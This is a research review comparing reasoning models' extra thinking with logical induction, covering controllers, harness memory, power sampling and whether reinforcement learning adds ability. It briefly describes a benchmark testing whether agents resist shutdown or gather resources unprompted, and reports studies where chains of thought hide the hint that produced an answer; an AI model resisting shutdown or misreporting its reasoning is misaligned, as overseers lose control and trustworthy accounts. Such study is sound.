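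General ability does not seem to be enough to make a good controller. Wen and colleagues also used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model with 552 billion parameters, as the controller. Average accuracy was 7.6 points higher with the small controller, and output was slightly shorter. Unlike the much larger model, the small controller had been trained on the results of its interventions.

Language models can do better when software presents the decision to them explicitly. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, built a system for long tasks in which one language model, the controller, directs other model calls, or workers. In each cycle, the controller reviews what the workers have found, lists possible next steps, compares them with the remaining budget and assigns the chosen work. In a proof, for example, it might have a worker check one doubtful lemma before assigning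 another full attempt. The controller estimates the value of each option in words and has no special training for the task.

Dahal and colleagues compared the explicit controller with a simpler agent that chose each action in a single call. Both had the same workers and the same limit on model calls, including the controller's. On a test of reconstructing computer programs, GPT-5.5 scored 71.5% with the explicit controller and 63.7% without it. Across four benchmarks and three models, the explicit controller did better in all 12 comparisons, by an average of about 4 points on each benchmark. With small budgets, however, the overhead of deciding what to do could outweigh the benefit.

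Unlike the models in the exams, the controller in this system was always given the remaining budget when it compared options. That may explain part of the difference in how well they allocated computation. But the system also had a persistent memory and a different way of passing information to the workers, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these from the effect of weighing options. Equal numbers of calls can also use different numbers of tokens.

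### Whether a model would pay for more thinking

No published experiment appears to offer a language model a larger thinking budget in exchange for something else it pursues. Fan and colleagues' exams come close, because tokens used on one question are no longer available for the others. But the model loses nothing by using the whole budget, so the exams test how it divides thinking between questions, not whether it would give up points for more thinking. In Sun and colleagues' test, a model could choose its effort setting without giving anything up.

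*Instrumental Choices* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether AI agents, without being told to, act in ways that would be useful for many different goals, such as resisting shutdown or gaining resources. Taking extra computing power would not show that an agent prefers longer deliberation, because it could use that power to run more programs or copies of itself.

There is no direct evidence that reasoning models want more thinking, and the token budgets they leave unused are some evidence against it. Even a model that accepted a sensible penalty for extra tokens might have learned to do so from a training reward that penalized token use. An experimenter would need to test it with penalties and tasks unlike those in training to tell whether it was weighing how much the tokens could improve its answer.

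## The view that the two kinds of computation are too different to compare

Reasoning models could pass every test described so far without improving in the way that logical induction describes. Chess programs and weather simulations also do better with more computation, and nobody takes them as evidence for a theory of belief. The theorems about logical induction can't establish a closer connection, because they concern unlimited time. Changing a logical inductor's probabilities at finitely many stages of its computation leaves it a logical inductor, so the theory is consistent with any behaviour over a period as short as one chain of thought. A case for comparing reasoning models with logical inductors has to rest on how each works.

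### One question or all of them

Logical induction divides computing time into days. Each day a deductive process supplies newly proved theorems, and the reasoner, called a logical inductor, revises its probabilities for every sentence in its language. One result can therefore shift its beliefs about many other claims. Garrabrant and colleagues write that when Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gap between primes, they were tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, which his proof did not settle. A logical inductor also learns from patterns in similar cases, so if a program's outputs always fall within a certain range, the inductor comes to expect this of later outputs before it has had time to compute them.

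A chain of thought usually has no effect beyond its own conversation. A model may use 10,000 tokens to find a useful lemma, but the next conversation starts without it because the model's weights, which hold whatever general beliefs it has, have not changed. On this view, a chain of thought produces an answer but does not improve the model's general beliefs the way a logical inductor's computation improves its own.

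The best reply is that the software around a model determines much of what it carries forward. ARC Prize's September 2026 tests of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, mentioned earlier, compared two harnesses, meaning the software that connects the model to the game. The standard harness keeps only the model's own notes, while the provider adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning and compresses long histories. Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, but at different effort settings. At equal settings, the scores were:

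| Effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |

Among these settings, keeping earlier reasoning helped most when the model did the least new reasoning. The adapter also used 49% fewer tokens in total on the combinations of game and setting that Astra solved with both harnesses. The improvement evidently came from reusing computation rather than adding more.

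OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness deleted the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI was testing its own model and gave scores only for the two changes together.

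These results weaken the objection about memory, because thinking can accumulate over a long task if the software lets it. The objection about scope remains. The preserved reasoning covers one game, and some of it is observation rather than deliberation, because the games respond to every move. A permanent file of notes would cover more than one game, but the model would still have to find the right note and work out how it applies to a new question. A logical inductor, by contrast, updates its other probabilities before anyone asks about them.

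### Training as the counterpart of the day count

Training resembles the passing of days more closely than a chain of thought does. It changes the weights, so one training step can alter a model's answers to many questions, and the change lasts. Most training text contains facts about the world, so learning from it reduces empirical as well as logical uncertainty. Reinforcement learning on mathematics separates the two better, because the right answer already follows from the problem. The grade a program gives the model's attempt is therefore more like a newly proved theorem than a new observation.

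If each training step corresponds to a day in Garrabrant and colleagues' theory, a chain of thought corresponds to work within a single day. The algorithm with which they construct a logical inductor also does a long calculation each day before it settles on its probabilities, and the theory's guarantees don't cover the unfinished calculation. Beliefs measured midway through a chain would then have no counterpart in the theory, so neither their calibration nor their drift would be evidence for or against the parallel.

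But training has a different aim from logical induction. A logical inductor must assign probabilities that no polynomial-time trader can exploit, while reinforcement learning usually rewards right answers and ignores stated probabilities. As a result, Damani and colleagues' model stated near-certainty about everything. Training also stops when developers release the model.

Neither training nor thinking alone corresponds to the number of days a reasoner spends deliberating, but reinforcement learning combines the two. The model thinks about a problem, a program checks the result, and training on the successful chains of thought changes the weights the model will use on later problems. Over many rounds, the results of thinking become lasting dispositions. This is the closest thing in current practice to a reasoner that revises its beliefs day after day. Much of the evidence for the parallel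 would therefore have to come from comparing models before and after training, but most studies of test-time compute vary how long a single trained model thinks.

### Proved statements and fallible text

In logical induction, the deductive process supplies only theorems, and the growing list of them determines what each bet is worth. Fallible reasoning comes from the traders that the algorithm simulates to set its probabilities, and some of these follow foolish strategies. A trader that keeps betting on bad reasoning loses its money and its influence on the reasoner's probabilities.

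A chain of thought has no such separation between the reasoning and the record that later reasoning relies on. Baptista and colleagues note that language models are "not equipped with any rigorous logical or inferential constraints", so a false step enters the record in the same way as a true one. If a model writes that 17 × 24 = 418, when the product is 408, every later step can follow correctly from the wrong number. Reasoning models do correct earlier steps, but they find errors with the same fallible process that made them. A logical inductor can assign an unproved lemma a probability of 70% while it explores the consequences. A chain usually states the lemma without a probability, and the uncertainty is lost unless the model writes it down or keeps it in its internal state.

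Connecting the model to a proof checker supplies some of what is missing. In Adamczewski and Bloom's tests, described earlier, GPT-6 Astra resolved 5 of Erdős's 68 open conjectures with proofs checked by a program. If a model checks each lemma before using it, the lemmas it builds on are as reliable as statements from a deductive process, even if much unreliable thinking went into finding them.

The match is still partial. A deductive process eventually produces every theorem, whatever the reasoner does, while a checker responds only to proofs that the model submits. A rejected proof also leaves the claim open, since a proof of a true claim can fail because of a small error. And the checker only accepts or rejects proofs, whereas a logical inductor would have assigned a probability to each of the 63 conjectures that Astra never resolved and revised it as related theorems came in. Adamczewski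 and Bloom's results cover only proofs that were found, so they can't show whether Astra's estimates for the unresolved conjectures improved. Experimenters could find out by asking for a probability before and after each long attempt and scoring both once someone settles the conjecture.

### Revising beliefs or reading them out

A sceptic can argue that a model with fixed weights never revises anything. For a given question, the chance of each answer is

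P(answer | question) = Σ P(chain | question) · P(answer | chain, question),

summed over all the chains the model might write. The weights fix every term on the right before the first token appears. Thinking, on this account, only draws from a distribution that was there all along.

This argument proves too much, because it also applies to a logical inductor, whose algorithm and deductive process fix its probabilities for every future day, just as the axioms fix the digits of pi. Anyone who wants these results still has to compute them. A narrower version is harder to dismiss, because some uses of extra computation, such as a majority vote, only estimate more precisely what the model already tends to say.

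Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, took models that had not gone through reinforcement learning for reasoning and made them favour the chains to which they already assigned the highest probability. Their method, power sampling, raises the probability of each whole chain to a power, usually 4, so a chain twice as probable as another gets 16 times the weight. Lowering a model's temperature does the same to one token at a time, which can favour different chains. Suppose that first token A leads to a single chain with probability 0.4, and first token B leads to three chains with probability 0.2 each. Squaring the probabilities of the first tokens favours B, since 0.6² = 0.36 and 0.4² = 0.16. Squaring the probabilities of whole chains favours A, since 0.4² = 0.16 and 3 × 0.2² = 0.12.

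No program can list every chain, so Karan and Du use an approximation. Their program picks a random point in the text, has the model rewrite everything after it, and uses the model's own probabilities to decide whether to keep the new version. It gets no information about whether an answer is right. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at low temperature and 74.8% with power sampling. Reinforcement learning brought the same model to 78.5%. Power sampling generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Its accuracy rose with the number of rewriting steps up to about ten, then levelled off.

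That curve looks like the ones that supporters of the favourable view cite, but it comes from approximating a fixed target more and more closely. A rise in accuracy with computation is therefore not enough to show that a model is working out something new.

Later work suggests that power sampling has narrow limits. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained by reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, power sampling recovered only 17.7% of the gain from training. Part of the contrast with Karan and Du arises because Zhang and colleagues measured the gain from a model already sampling at a reduced temperature. Measured that way, power sampling recovers 61% of the gain in Karan and Du's experiment, instead of 87%. On the harder AIME problems, Zhang and colleagues found no consistent gain from power sampling. *A Critical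 Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that power sampling beats low-temperature sampling only when the base model already suits the task reasonably well.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

The same dispute applies to training. If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the base model already had, then even the closest counterpart to the day count might be a form of reading out.

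Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeded. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training reduces that 1% to zero while making other problems easier, the model's score rises when it gets one attempt per problem but falls when it gets many.

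*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that this measure gives credit for lucky guesses. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. The paper reports that trained models do better than base models at every number of attempts when the reasoning also has to be correct. Yue and colleagues had checked some chains of reasoning by hand. On problems the base model got right less than 5% of the time, they found at least one sound chain for 24 of 25 grade-school problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems. Guessing seems unlikely to explain all of their result, though the samples are small.

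There is also a mechanical reason why training might stay within the base model's reach. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set it out for a common training method, which compares each attempt at a problem with the others:

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards,

with a small constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If every attempt fails, every reward and the average are zero, so every advantage is zero and the problem teaches the model nothing. Cai and colleagues got around this by adding a few solutions from a teacher for problems at the edge of the model's ability. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts then rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning changed it by −0.5. The teacher's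 solutions came from outside, however, so the models didn't extend their reach by computation alone.

In other experiments, models learned to combine existing skills in new ways. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models learned to write programs that simulate moving objects. After training, they solved 60–70% of problems that combined skills in ways they had not practised, compared with almost none before, but they still failed on qualitatively new kinds of motion. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen examples of two-part problems learned through reinforcement learning to solve problems with three to five parts. Models that knew the separate skills but had seen no combined examples did not improve. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent did better with two attempts than its base model with sixteen. However, Yue and colleagues saw base models outperform trained ones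 at tens or hundreds of attempts, so a comparison that stops at sixteen may end too early to show this. A search agent also gathers new information.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training builds new composite abilities by making simple steps more reliable. The two sides can disagree about similar evidence because gains on each step multiply. If a model gets each of five steps right half the time, it completes all five 3% of the time. Raising each step to 90% increases that to 59%. People could describe this as making five old skills more reliable, or as enabling the model to solve a problem it could hardly ever solve before. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) treats the difference as a matter of degree, and argues that behaviour entirely out of a model's reach requires new information, tools or ways of learning.

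Zhang and colleagues looked for the source of the gain inside individual chains. They ran the base and trained models side by side on 120 AIME problems. The base model generated the text except where the two models' most likely next tokens differed, at about 4% of positions, where they used the trained model's token.

| What wrote the chain | Right on one attempt | Solved at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
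| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice at disagreements | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The borrowed tokens recovered about nine tenths of the gain and nearly doubled the average response length, from 3,248 tokens to 6,217. The base model could evidently write most of a successful chain but tended to miss a few turning points, and training had taught the other model what to write there. With 256 attempts, the base and trained models both reached about 61%, while the combination reached 67.5%. The combination's lead over the base model could be due to chance, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that training created new lines of reasoning.

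On balance, reinforcement learning on its own seems mainly to make successful chains more likely and to extend skills that a model already has in part. This is still similar to what a logical inductor does. A logical inductor doesn't invent the claims it comes to believe, since every sentence is in its language from the start, and it learns by moving probability towards the true ones. A model whose chance of giving the right answer rises from 10% to 19% has also moved probability towards the truth. But the finding is evidence against the idea that longer thinking or more training of this kind can keep improving a model's answers without limit, as a logical inductor's beliefs do by definition in the long run.

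### What the text leaves out

A logical inductor's beliefs are its published probabilities. A model's chain of thought is also open to read, but it may omit what produced the answer. Researchers test this by planting a hint in the prompt and comparing the model's answers with and without it. If the hint changes the answer, an accurate account of the reasoning should mention it. Kraishan summarises two such studies. Turpin and colleagues showed that a chain of thought can justify an answer without mentioning the cue that produced it. Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same in reasoning models, which mentioned a hint less than half the time when it had changed their answer.

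More recent work supports the same conclusion. Boppana and colleagues (2026) could often predict a model's final answer from its internal activations long before a reader of the chain could. Zhang and colleagues' borrowed tokens would also be hard for a reader to interpret. In 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed every time, about three quarters of the changes were ordinary differences of wording, and less than 3% were words such as "Wait", so a reader would have trouble telling from the text which choices mattered. For the most capable models, the reasoning text may not be available at all. ARC Prize, for example, could not see the hidden reasoning that its adapter preserved for Astra.

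However, the favourable view only requires the chain to help the model compute, not to explain the computation accurately. A student's rough working can be essential to getting the answer and still be a poor guide to how the student thought of it. There is good evidence that chains do help. Astra's scores fell sharply when it lost access to its earlier reasoning, and in Prystawski and colleagues' experiments, irrelevant intermediate steps brought no benefit.

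A model that takes the right answer from a hint in the prompt, without mentioning the hint, has not worked the answer out. Its success is therefore not evidence that thinking reduced its logical uncertainty, however careful its written argument looks. Reading the chain of thought won't reliably reveal this, so experimenters have to remove possible hints and check whether thinking still helps. Sun and colleagues did this by hiding the repository history that contained the correct fixes.

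### Differences that defeat the comparison and differences that limit it

Some of these differences would also rule out comparing a logical inductor with a human mathematician, who forgets results, works from notes that contain mistakes and can't always say where an idea came from. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that their algorithm is inefficient and impractical. A difference between the theory and every practical reasoner is hardly a reason to reject the comparison with language models in particular. The more serious differences are those that offer another explanation for the models' gains or leave the models without the means by which a logical inductor improves.

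| Difference | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|
| The theorems concern unlimited time | Defeats any claim that they apply to a chain of thought |
| Repeated sampling leaves the model's tendencies unchanged | Defeats the comparison for votes and power sampling, but not for steps that build on earlier results |
| Nothing outside the chain removes its errors | Defeats any expectation that more thinking must eventually correct a belief; a proof checker restores part of it |
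| A chain concerns one question and the weights stay fixed | Limits the comparison to one task; memory extends it and training does so further |
| Training may mostly bring out existing ability | Limits how far improvement can go |
| The text may omit what produced the answer | Limits what the chain can show, but not what controlled tests of accuracy can |

The lack of outside correction is the most damaging of these for an ordinary chain of thought. A logical inductor can consult any number of bad strategies because it keeps receiving theorems that make them lose. Without such correction, a longer chain gives a model more chances both to find its mistakes and to build on them, and the theory gives no reason to expect that finding them will outweigh building on them.
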